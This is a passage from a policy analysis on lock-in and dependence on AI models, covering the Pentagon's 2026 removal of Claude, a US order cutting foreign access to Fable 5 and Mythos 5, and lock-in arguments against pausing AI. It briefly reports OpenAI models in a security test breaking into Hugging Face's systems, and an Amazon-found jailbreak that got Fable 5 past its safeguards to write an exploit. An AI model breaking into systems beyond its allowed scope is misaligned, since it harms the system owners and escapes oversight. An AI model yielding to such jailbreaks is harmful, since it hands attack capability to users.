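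Controlling a copy of a model also protects users from the developer's own restrictions. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Rhodium Group reports that Hugging Face first tried to get help from closed models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. Hugging Face then ran the Chinese model GLM 5.2 on its own machines to contain the attack.

### How strong is the case for lock-in?

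Rhodium Group judges that it is hard to lock users into a model, because switching models is far easier than replacing hardware and many companies already run several at once. It therefore expects Beijing to use the popularity of Chinese models to sell applications, devices and eventually data centres with Chinese chips, all of which would be harder to switch away from.

The strongest evidence against Rhodium's judgement is the premium that users paid for closed models in 2025. In the study that Taboga cites, closed models handled about 80 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens from May to September, although they cost eight times as much as open models, which performed about 90 per cent as well. The study estimated that moving more work to open models could save about $25 billion a year worldwide. If users could switch easily, it is hard to see why they kept paying so much more, especially on OpenRouter,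 where switching takes little technical effort.

Users stayed with more expensive models partly because a small difference in quality can matter a great deal. Suppose one model gets 99 per cent of steps right and another 97 per cent. On a task with 20 steps, the first finishes without a mistake 82 per cent of the time and the second only 54 per cent. A company whose employees have to find and fix the mistakes may save money by paying eight times as much for the more accurate model. Some users also distrusted Chinese suppliers or had not yet tested the alternatives.

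The four American developers' share of OpenRouter traffic then fell from 62 to 23 per cent in six months as cheap models improved. Many existing users sent work elsewhere even though they had the same software and habits, which suggests that the premium did not come mainly from lock-in.

The Ramp and Menlo figures are consistent with stronger lock-in among ordinary businesses, most of which lack Lindy's engineers and don't have an AI bill larger than their payroll. But these businesses may also be staying because they are satisfied. A good test would be to follow companies that use a developer's own agent, which has security approval and a year of stored memory, after a rival offers an equally good one at half the price. If most of them stay, the developer has locked them in. Nobody has yet published such a study, and few companies have used these agents long enough for one.

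## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

In early 2026, the Pentagon had six months to remove Claude while American forces were fighting Iran. Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the US military's classified networks. The military could not put off the change, as a business can when it finds switching AI models too much trouble.

### How Claude got in first

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company approved for classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Anthropic signed a $200 million defence contract in July 2025. The Pentagon hired Google, OpenAI and xAI at the same time (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*), but their models were not yet running on classified networks.

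Military staff used Claude to summarise intelligence, search large datasets and write software. Claude also ran inside the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform for analysing intelligence and targeting weapons. Every regional command was using Maven by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. On 27 February, a day after Anthropic rejected what officials had called their final offer, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave it six months to hand its work to another provider. The formal designation followed in early March.

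Anthropic sued. In August, a federal court in California struck down one of two legal designations but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic said it was considering further review (Deutscher, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon’s Claude ban*).

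### What had to change

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was simple to swap one model for another. Replacing the things around the model took longer.

A new model must pass security reviews before anyone can use it on a classified network, and officials must recertify the systems that relied on the old one. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office on a classified network takes months.

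Palantir also had to rebuild parts of Maven. A Reuters investigation in Air Force Times in March found that Maven contained prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Such a workflow might extract the locations from a hundred field reports, compare them with yesterday's list and summarize the changes. If the new model writes coordinates in a different format, the comparison can fail even though the model has read every report correctly, so engineers have to retest the whole workflow.

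Some users had built agents to sift through large amounts of data and expected to lose those agents in the move. But Kahn described the military's Claude as closer to a chatbot than an agent that acts freely. It worked only in certain parts of the classified environment and could not fire a weapon. A model that could act across many systems would probably have been harder to remove, because each permission would have needed its own review.

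Staff also had to change their habits. Every model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and people who had used Claude for months knew which answers to double-check. Kahn worried that early in the change, staff might fall into automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. They might keep looking for Claude's mistakes and overlook the new model's.

### The forecasts and the result

People close to the work expected removing Claude to be slow. One defence official admitted it would be a "huge pain" to disentangle, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). A contractor told Reuters that recertifying the affected systems could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an existing one.

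Some staff deliberately delayed removing Claude. They were still using it to build workflows, or expected Anthropic and the government to settle. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly in expectation of a settlement.

Waiting for a settlement could be reasonable. If a team can rebuild its workflows in 100 hours now, or in 130 hours in a rush at the end, waiting takes fewer hours on average whenever the chance of a settlement that makes the work unnecessary is above 23 per cent. Part of the delay may therefore have come from doubts about the order rather than from the difficulty of the work.

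The Pentagon lined up replacements quickly. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, according to the *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Warren's office: Google, OpenAI, xAI's new owner SpaceX, Nvidia, Reflection, and the cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

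On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified AI workload had moved off Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026) reported his remarks in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Michael did not explain how officials had measured the workload. If one large system handles most of the requests, moving that system alone could produce the 90% figure even if dozens of small ones still use Claude.

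The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had originally planned to finish by the end of August, so the removal ended just over a month late. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's story, gives the delay as about two months and attributes it to Claude's presence in several systems.

| | Time |
|---|---|
| Hegseth's order | 6 months |
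| Contractor's forecast for recertification | "months" |
| Saunders's forecast for certifying a new system | 12–18 months |
| Outcome | about 7 months |

Saunders may still have been right, because he was describing a bigger job than changing the model inside Maven, which Palantir did while keeping Maven itself. The Pentagon also runs its own approval process, so it could give the replacements priority, whereas a hospital or bank can't tell an outside regulator to do that.

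Seven months is longer than the start-up Lindy took to move most of its work from Claude to DeepSeek, which was about two months, but far shorter than the seven years Britain gave its mobile operators to remove Huawei.

### When did Maven stop using Claude?

Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", but the BBC's sources said Claude was still being used in Maven in late September.

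Both accounts could be partly true, since different users of Maven may have moved at different times. A Marine Corps colonel said as early as 20 March that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. Michael may also have counted Maven as moved once its users could choose other models, even if some old workflows still ran on Claude. But his statement covered "all" of the work, so it was false if the BBC's sources are right.

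Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and was speaking after the planned date had passed, so he had reason to present the move as nearly finished. The BBC's sources were anonymous, so it is hard to judge how much of Maven they could see. The June tests don't settle the matter, because Palantir could have moved Maven in June or July and Michael could still have called that "months ago" in September.

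The disagreement affects what we can learn about how hard it is to switch models. If Maven moved early, even a system full of Claude-based workflows took only a few months to convert. But if it was among the last to finish, rebuilding those workflows may have delayed the whole project.

### Did operations suffer?

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude and that operations had not suffered (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). In September, Michael had said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster than either.

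Sankar and Michael both had an interest in describing the switch as painless. Palantir's contracts related to Maven could be worth more than $1 billion, and in March Fortune (2026) had predicted that a forced change of model would be costly for the company and damage its reputation. Sankar also said that the freedom to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth, so a painless switch at the Pentagon was good advertising. Neither man gave measurements, such as how long analysts took to do the same task before and after the change.

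Users described losses, at least early on. In March one official said staff were doing some of Claude's work by hand in Microsoft Excel. Another said developers were frustrated at losing Claude Code, although this official thought they should not rely on a single tool. A contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. All three spoke before the replacements were widely available, and newer versions may have solved some of the problems.

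In September, an official complained to Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, where users could not build agents or connect a model to their email. Claude had never been on GenAI.mil, so its removal from classified networks can't explain the difference.

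Most likely, many users lost time for several months but no major operation stopped. Sankar's statement is compatible with this, but also with analysts having missed more of the models' errors for a time, as Kahn feared, because such mistakes may come to light only much later.

Sankar gave another figure that is more relevant to dependence. He said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, but that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. At 40 hours a week, that cuts the work from 4,000 hours to four. Even if he exaggerated greatly, losing all its AI models would hurt the Pentagon far more than replacing one with another.

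### From one supplier to several

Michael said that, whatever one thought of the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model". He said the leading model changes every month, so a military tied to one developer could easily end up with an inferior product.

The Pentagon had signed contracts with three of Anthropic's rivals eight months before it needed them, but their models could not immediately replace Claude because they still had to pass the reviews for classified networks.

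By October, users who built applications on Maven could choose among models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron. The Pentagon had already added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil on 31 August, alongside Google's Gemini. An official told Vincent (*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026) that the aim was an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock".

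Several of the eight companies with Pentagon agreements mainly supply chips or cloud services, so the agreements provide less variety than they appear to. Palantir's Maven makes it easier to exchange models, but the Pentagon's reliance on Palantir itself has grown. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes the department's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems. Switching suppliers could therefore be much harder in a dispute with Palantir than it was in the dispute with Anthropic.

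Google's history with the programme shows how little being first can matter. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Google was an early partner in Project Maven, which produced the platform, but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. In 2026 the Pentagon included Google's models among the replacements for Claude.

### What Anthropic's position was worth

Anthropic had about as strong a position as a model developer could hope for. It was the first to deploy, it had no approved rival on classified networks, and many of its users thought Claude was the best model available. It still could not get the Pentagon to accept two limits on military use of Claude.

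OpenAI added limits on surveillance to its own agreement soon after signing, but Scientific American attributes this to a public and internal backlash, not to the Pentagon's dependence on Claude.

The military nevertheless did depend on Claude for several months. It kept using Claude in the Iran conflict after blacklisting its developer, and the six-month period shows that officials did not think they could stop at once. Anthropic chose to cooperate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the priority was to avoid depriving troops of important tools during major combat (Fortune, 2026). Because Palantir hosted Claude inside secure military networks, Anthropic might not have been able to switch it off overnight, but it could have made the transition harder by refusing to help.

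Most governments would find such an exit harder. The Pentagon could pay for the work and had several replacements nearly as capable as Claude. If the next-best model had been far worse, the Pentagon would have had a stronger reason to accept Anthropic's terms. Its size also made rival companies eager to help, whereas a small country's health ministry might have to wait.

The replacements were also American. The Pentagon needed protection only against a quarrel with one company, but a foreign government that relies on American models also has to consider orders from Washington like the one the Commerce Department issued in June 2026. If three suppliers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of withdrawing in a given year, the chance of losing all three would be one in 8,000. But if there were a 5 per cent chance of a single order covering all three, adding the second and third suppliers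 wouldn't reduce that risk.

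## The June 2026 cutoff of foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a US government order cut off all foreign users' access to two American AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The cutoff is also the closest test so far of whether a state can exploit other countries' dependence on its models.

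### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter, which News Times (2026) quotes from a Bloomberg report, required a licence before any "foreign person" anywhere could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the company faced criminal charges if it did not comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans.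 Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day.

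### The jailbreak

The order followed a report by Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. He also said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls only after the company refused.

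Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic thought the danger was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. It adds that every other model Anthropic tested could also write the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did not deprive attackers of any ability described in the jailbreak report. Anthropic was judging its own product, but *The Anthropic episode*, by Christakis, cites *New York Times* reporting that some of the officials involved later found the jailbreak report misleading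 for much the same reason.

The company still changed its safeguards. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also stops more harmless programming requests than the old one did.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department's power over exports does not cover what Americans do at home. Its authority over Fable 5 therefore depended on the unsettled legal question of whether someone in Paris who sends a prompt to an American server and gets an answer back has received an export.

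Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners.

The government's case begins with export rules, which have long covered intangible technology as well as goods. They treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the argument that if a jailbreak could give foreigners a cyber capability, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical details later. Commerce could add that access lets rivals copy a model by distillation.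 Rozenshtein raises the possibility that an answer containing attack code might itself count as controlled technology.

On the other side, a user of Fable 5 never receives its weights or source code. In 2016 the department decided that potential access to technology does not amount to releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The rules also let foreigners in the United States receive object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation is laborious too, so the chance that a user might attempt it seems a weak reason to treat a chat as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives also passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use, which it would have had little reason to do if the department already had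 that power.

The objections seem stronger to me than the government's case, at least for ordinary conversations.

However, the department did not need a strong legal case to cut off access that month. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, 11 days after the order, and the controls ended a week later. A government can impose a short cutoff with doubtful legal authority, but to keep threatening cutoffs over a long period it would need authority that holds up in court.

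In 2019, Farrell and Newman thought the US government lacked institutions for ordering American internet companies to shut out another country, but export control has now served that purpose.

### A cutoff with no demand attached

The order showed that Washington can cut off foreigners' access to a model within hours. It did not test whether a cutoff can change a foreign government's conduct, because Washington asked foreign governments for nothing. France, for example, could not have regained access to Fable 5 by dropping a tax on American technology companies, because Washington had not offered that deal.

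Anthropic made the concessions. It promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, computing power for their research, and advance copies of its reports on misuse, although part of this extended existing cooperation. Kessler told Congress that other developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. The order hurt Anthropic because the company needed its customers. Washington therefore exploited a supplier's dependence on its users, the reverse of what the first-mover claim describes.

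Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues that the order was not aimed at Europeans, though many of them took it that way. The administration reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, but American law offered no quick way to order that. Emergency sanctions powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production. Export controls were available immediately, and they happen to distinguish between Americans and foreigners. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* likewise argues that officials knew Anthropic could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone.

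This is convincing for the first two weeks, when Americans also lost access to the models, but it fits the partial reopening less well. According to Reddie (2026), the organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June were major American companies and government agencies. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. Whatever the intention in June, a British bank that used Mythos 5 to look for flaws in its systems had to wait longer than an approved American one.

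For a foreign government, an accidental cutoff may be more worrying than a deliberate one. A country can give way to a threat, but no concession would have protected it from a cutoff that came from a dispute between Anthropic and the Commerce Department. Washington gained no influence over its allies but gave them a reason to prepare for another cutoff.

### From speeches to contracts

Politicians responded first, with statements that committed them to little. In France, former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can cut off those who depend on it. The presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau made the same point about nations, and Jordan Bardella, from a rival party, urged support for the French developer Mistral. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports similar alarm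 elsewhere. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. Her German colleague Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

The British MP Al Carns said that British hospitals had been piloting the model, but any pilot of Fable 5 was at most three days old. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, criticised Britain for putting AI safety rules ahead of building its own capacity, an argument he could have made without the cutoff.

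On 15 June, the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, published *Dependence Day?* (2026), which called the cutoff an unprecedented step towards making denials of access normal. It proposed more European computing power that American companies would not absorb, more frontier research, public policy to build up demand as well as supply, and recruiting engineers from abroad. These policies would be expensive, and the council was only recommending them.

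Alex Stamos, the security chief of the software firm Corridor, told The Verge that American companies were rushing to arrange backups with foreign suppliers of open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. He didn't say how many companies, and a backup contract can be cheap if the customer pays only for what it uses. Still, arranging a backup shows more commitment than making a speech, because somebody has to test and approve the second model.

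In the most expensive response, France decided to replace Palantir with a domestic supplier and cited the Anthropic cutoff as a reason, Tom's Hardware reports. France's domestic intelligence service had wanted a French alternative for years, so the cutoff probably hastened or justified the decision more than it caused it. Palantir's software is also much harder to replace than a model, as the Pentagon's experience with Maven suggests.

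Other costly measures that came up in the debate predated the cutoff. The European Commission had proposed its sovereignty package on 3 June, nine days before the order, and the European Parliament had already replaced Google with the French search engine Qwant. Nolan reported four days after the cutoff that Mistral was in talks to raise $3.5 billion, but a funding round of that size takes longer than that to arrange. The cutoff strengthened the case for all of these projects, but it is much harder to find government spending that would not have happened without it.

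Many European companies did not want sovereignty requirements. In June the German software company SAP wrote that fully local infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable", according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. These companies object that European products may cost more, do less and improve more slowly. In a survey by the cloud platform CUDO Compute, 43 per cent of organisations said that cost and performance outweighed sovereignty. *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) cites the survey as evidence of attitudes until June. Zach Meyers, of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, told Raconteur that such firms "have a point", but that supporters of buying European see this as a short-term cost that would let local suppliers grow until they can compete.

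A company can reject sovereignty rules without accepting dependence. Siemens uses DeepSeek and Qwen as well as several American and European models, and Renault works with Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek. Both companies would lose something in an American cutoff but could keep working, because they use several suppliers even though no law required them to.

Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip supply chains, defended the curbs in July as brief and intended to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026). They were brief, but nobody outside the government could know that on 12 June, so a bank deciding whether to rebuild a system had to plan for a cutoff of unknown length. It is also doubtful that the curbs protected infrastructure, because the order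 applied to a French engineer defending a power grid but not to an American criminal. Both lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart.

### Did users leave?

Few people can have come to depend on Fable 5, because it had been available for only three days and anyone who lost it could return to Claude Opus 4.8, which they had probably been using the week before. The AI company Isaacus wrote on 13 June that the ban was unlikely to affect many users (*Our response to the US ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Security teams with Mythos 5 may have lost more, since older public models were less capable at their work. Even so, we cannot infer from the cutoff what would happen if the US government withdrew a model that had been running a country's tax office for two years.

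Traffic on OpenRouter shows no rush away from Anthropic:

| Week in June 2026 | All models (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's tokens (trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June, before the release | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 |
| 9–15 June, release and cutoff | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 |
| 16–22 June, cutoff | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 |
| 23–29 June, cutoff | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 |

Anthropic's share fell by about three percentage points after the cutoff, but it still handled over a fifth more tokens in each of the last two weeks than in the week before Fable 5 was released. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model released in the third week, took 4.7 per cent of the traffic that week and 6.7 per cent the next. Some of its users may have come from Fable 5, but many would have tried a cheap new model anyway. The figures do not separate foreign users from American ones, so it is unclear whether foreigners were quicker to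 leave.

The wider shift on OpenRouter from American to Chinese models had begun before the order. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* dates the rapid rise of Chinese open models there to March, and Fortune (2026) attributed the change to price and performance. To find an effect of the cutoff, we would need to see the shift speed up in June among the customers with the most to fear from Washington, such as foreign governments, but those customers seldom buy through OpenRouter.

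FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, expected the order to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing but not to reduce the company's value. It expected the delay because Anthropic would have to disclose a new risk, not because it expected weaker demand. Its median forecast of the company's market value 90 days after listing rose to $1.09 trillion. But shareholders care about total revenue, and a company can prosper even while foreign ministries quietly arrange alternatives.

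### Does using leverage destroy it?

Several commentators think Washington damaged its own position. CEPA, a think tank, wrote that the "blunt kill switch boomeranged". Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI in the long term.

A cutoff changes users' behaviour by changing how likely they think the next one is. Let *p* be the chance of a cutoff in a given year, *L* the loss it would cause a user without a backup, and *K* the yearly cost of keeping one ready. If the backup would prevent the whole loss, it is worth having when

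*p* × *L* > *K*.

Suppose a backup costs €50,000 a year, and a cutoff would cost a hospital group €2 million. The group should pay for the backup if it puts the risk of a cutoff above 2.5 per cent a year. If it thought the risk was 1 per cent before June and 5 per cent afterwards, the order would have changed its decision. A small consultancy that would lose €200,000 should not pay for the backup until the risk passes 25 per cent, so it will probably go without one.

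The users with the most to lose therefore have reason to protect themselves first, and they are the ones a threat would otherwise have influenced most. They can do so without leaving their American supplier. The hospital group, for example, can keep a tested copy of Qwen on its own machines and still send every request to Claude. American leverage would then fall while American market share stayed the same, which is another reason the argument cannot be settled with OpenRouter's figures.

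Using a power can also strengthen it, at least for a time. Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that almost nobody had taken the possibility of an American cutoff seriously until it happened. A threat to cut off access works only if foreign governments believe it, and after June they would have to. A ministry that needs 18 months to test a second model and get it approved would remain exposed to Washington's more credible threats during that time.

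How long the power lasts then depends on whether users can find a substitute. They already can for routine work, but not for the most advanced cyber defence, since Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Christakis warns that European banks and hospitals that gave up such models would only become easier to attack. But Tom's Hardware reports that when Anthropic introduced the first Mythos model in April 2026, it expected others to match it within 18 months, which would be by about October 2027. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue more generally that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

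"Destroys" is therefore too strong. The International Criminal Court moved away from Microsoft after its prosecutor lost his email, and China is replacing Nvidia, but American measures had hit both directly. Allies that only lost access to a three-day-old model for 18 days have weaker reasons to spend money on switching. A second cutoff, or one that reached an older and more widely used model, would raise *p* and make *L* easier to imagine.

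Washington could also slow the erosion by acting more predictably. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes an agency with legal authority to review the security of frontier models, a range of remedies milder than a shutdown, and eventually mutual recognition of reviews with allies. An ally that knew the grounds for a cutoff and had a part in the process could reasonably judge the risk to be lower and spend less on backups. Kessler showed little enthusiasm for such rules. When a congressman asked in July about his bureau's reliance on enforcement, he replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

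## What lock-in adds to the argument against pausing AI

A pause is a deliberate halt or delay in training, releasing or deploying more capable AI models, by one party or by agreement. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a milder request in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. President Trump rejected the idea within days.

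Opponents of a pause often answer that China would use the time to take America's place. When they rely on lock-in, their argument has four premises:

1. If one side pauses, its rival deploys better models first.
2. The users whom the rival wins in that time stay with it.
3. Their dependence gives the rival's government lasting power.
4. That loss is worse than the risk that the pause would have reduced.

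Someone who accepts the first three premises could still favour a pause, depending on how large they think the dangers of a catastrophe and of lasting dependence on China are. Suppose a pause would cut the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and lasting dependence would be a tenth as bad as the catastrophe. The pause is then worthwhile unless it raises the chance of lasting dependence by more than ten points. If there is a 60 per cent chance that China gets ahead during the pause, a 40 per cent chance that its new users then stay, and a 25 per cent chance that their dependence gives Beijing real power, the pause raises the chance of lasting dependence by six points, which is below the threshold. If someone puts all three chances at 70 per cent, the increase is 34 points and they should oppose the pause.

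### Who relies on lock-in

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, made the lock-in claim at a Senate hearing in May 2025, drawing the lesson from Huawei that "whoever gets there first will be difficult to supplant". Smith was arguing for easier exports, not against a pause, but if he is right, a rival that gets ahead during any delay will be hard to displace. Vice President JD Vance came closer to the full argument against pausing in a *New York Times* interview the same month. He feared that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", but he did not explain why they would be unable to switch back.

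In 2026, opponents of a slowdown more often cited China without explaining how a Chinese lead would do harm. When asked in September whether he would support slowing down, Trump replied that "Whoever wins AI wins", according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). Leavy (2026) endorsed that view in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Reuters reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson thought a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought it important to stay ahead.

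"Winning" in these remarks could mean more foreign customers, better weapons or faster growth. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes Trump's aim as American dominance in a geopolitical contest, which suggests that Trump cares about more than market share.

Several other reasons for opposing a pause do not depend on lock-in. Amodei has warned for years that an authoritarian government could use advanced AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A government can do both even if its model has no foreign customers.

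Another reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The Council on Foreign Relations published an analysis predicting that this will cut the time innovation takes from months to seconds. If so, a small lead in capability could become enormous before anyone had chosen a supplier.

A pause would also delay AI's benefits, whoever is ahead. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If a patient dies because a cure arrives a year late, changing suppliers later cannot reverse that death.

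Finally, some people want the more careful developer to stay ahead. Anthropic, in a paper about AI in 2028, argues that democracies must lead in "development and deployment" because the leaders can shape the rules and norms for AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that the size of the risks depends heavily on how people build AI. This reasoning overlaps with the lock-in argument where it assumes that rules last once a leader has set them. But even if its customers are free to leave, a careful leader can do good while it leads, for example by showing rivals that safe products sell.

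Amodei supports a slowdown but accepts much of the case against a one-sided pause. In September he said America should slow down only as far as it could without China catching up. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he wrote on 6 December that the American industry should not pause alone, and he called the chance of China joining a global pause "very low" but added that "we should try".

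### Which pauses could cost users

Lock-in bears most directly on a pause in deployment by one side. If American companies stopped signing up foreign customers for a year, a ministry abroad choosing its first model during that time would have to buy a Chinese or European one, or wait, however good the American models were.

In a release pause, companies withhold their new models but keep selling the old ones, so they risk losing only the customers who need something better. A training pause puts even fewer customers at risk at first, because companies can still release models they have already trained. They start to lose customers when rivals overtake those models.

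| Reason to oppose a pause | If users can switch easily | Kind of pause it counts against most |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | Fails | Deployment, then release |
| Military advantage | Survives | Training |
| Self-improving AI | Survives | Training |
| Growth and health | Survives | Deployment and release |
| Safer leadership | Mostly survives | Training and release |

If both sides agree to pause, neither gets a head start unless one cheats. A government might train a model in secret, but it cannot win a hundred million foreign users without being noticed. If a Chinese company broke the agreement by releasing a new model, its American competitors would see it on sale and could release models they had already trained. Fear of lock-in is therefore a weak reason to reject an agreed pause in release or deployment. Secret training is a serious worry, but mainly because of what a hidden model could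 do in a war or in AI research.

Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each can build. It argues that self-improving AI needs a huge amount of additional computing power, so even a crude limit would delay it considerably. Data centres are also hard to hide.

Such a limit would also affect the market, because the same data centres train models and serve customers. America has 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China has 15 per cent, a ratio of about five to one. If each country added capacity equal to, say, 15 per cent of today's world total, the ratio would fall to 90 to 30, or three to one. A complete freeze would keep it at five to one. America might therefore object to equal additions, and China to a freeze.

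### How long China would need to catch up

China gets a head start in quality only if an American pause lasts longer than China needs to catch up. The research group Epoch AI found that American developers had built every model at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025, and estimates from 2026 vary widely:

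| Comparison of the best American and Chinese models | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's AI Index | April 2026 | 2.7% in performance |
| Artificial Analysis index, older version | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, new version | December 2026 | 65 points against 47 |

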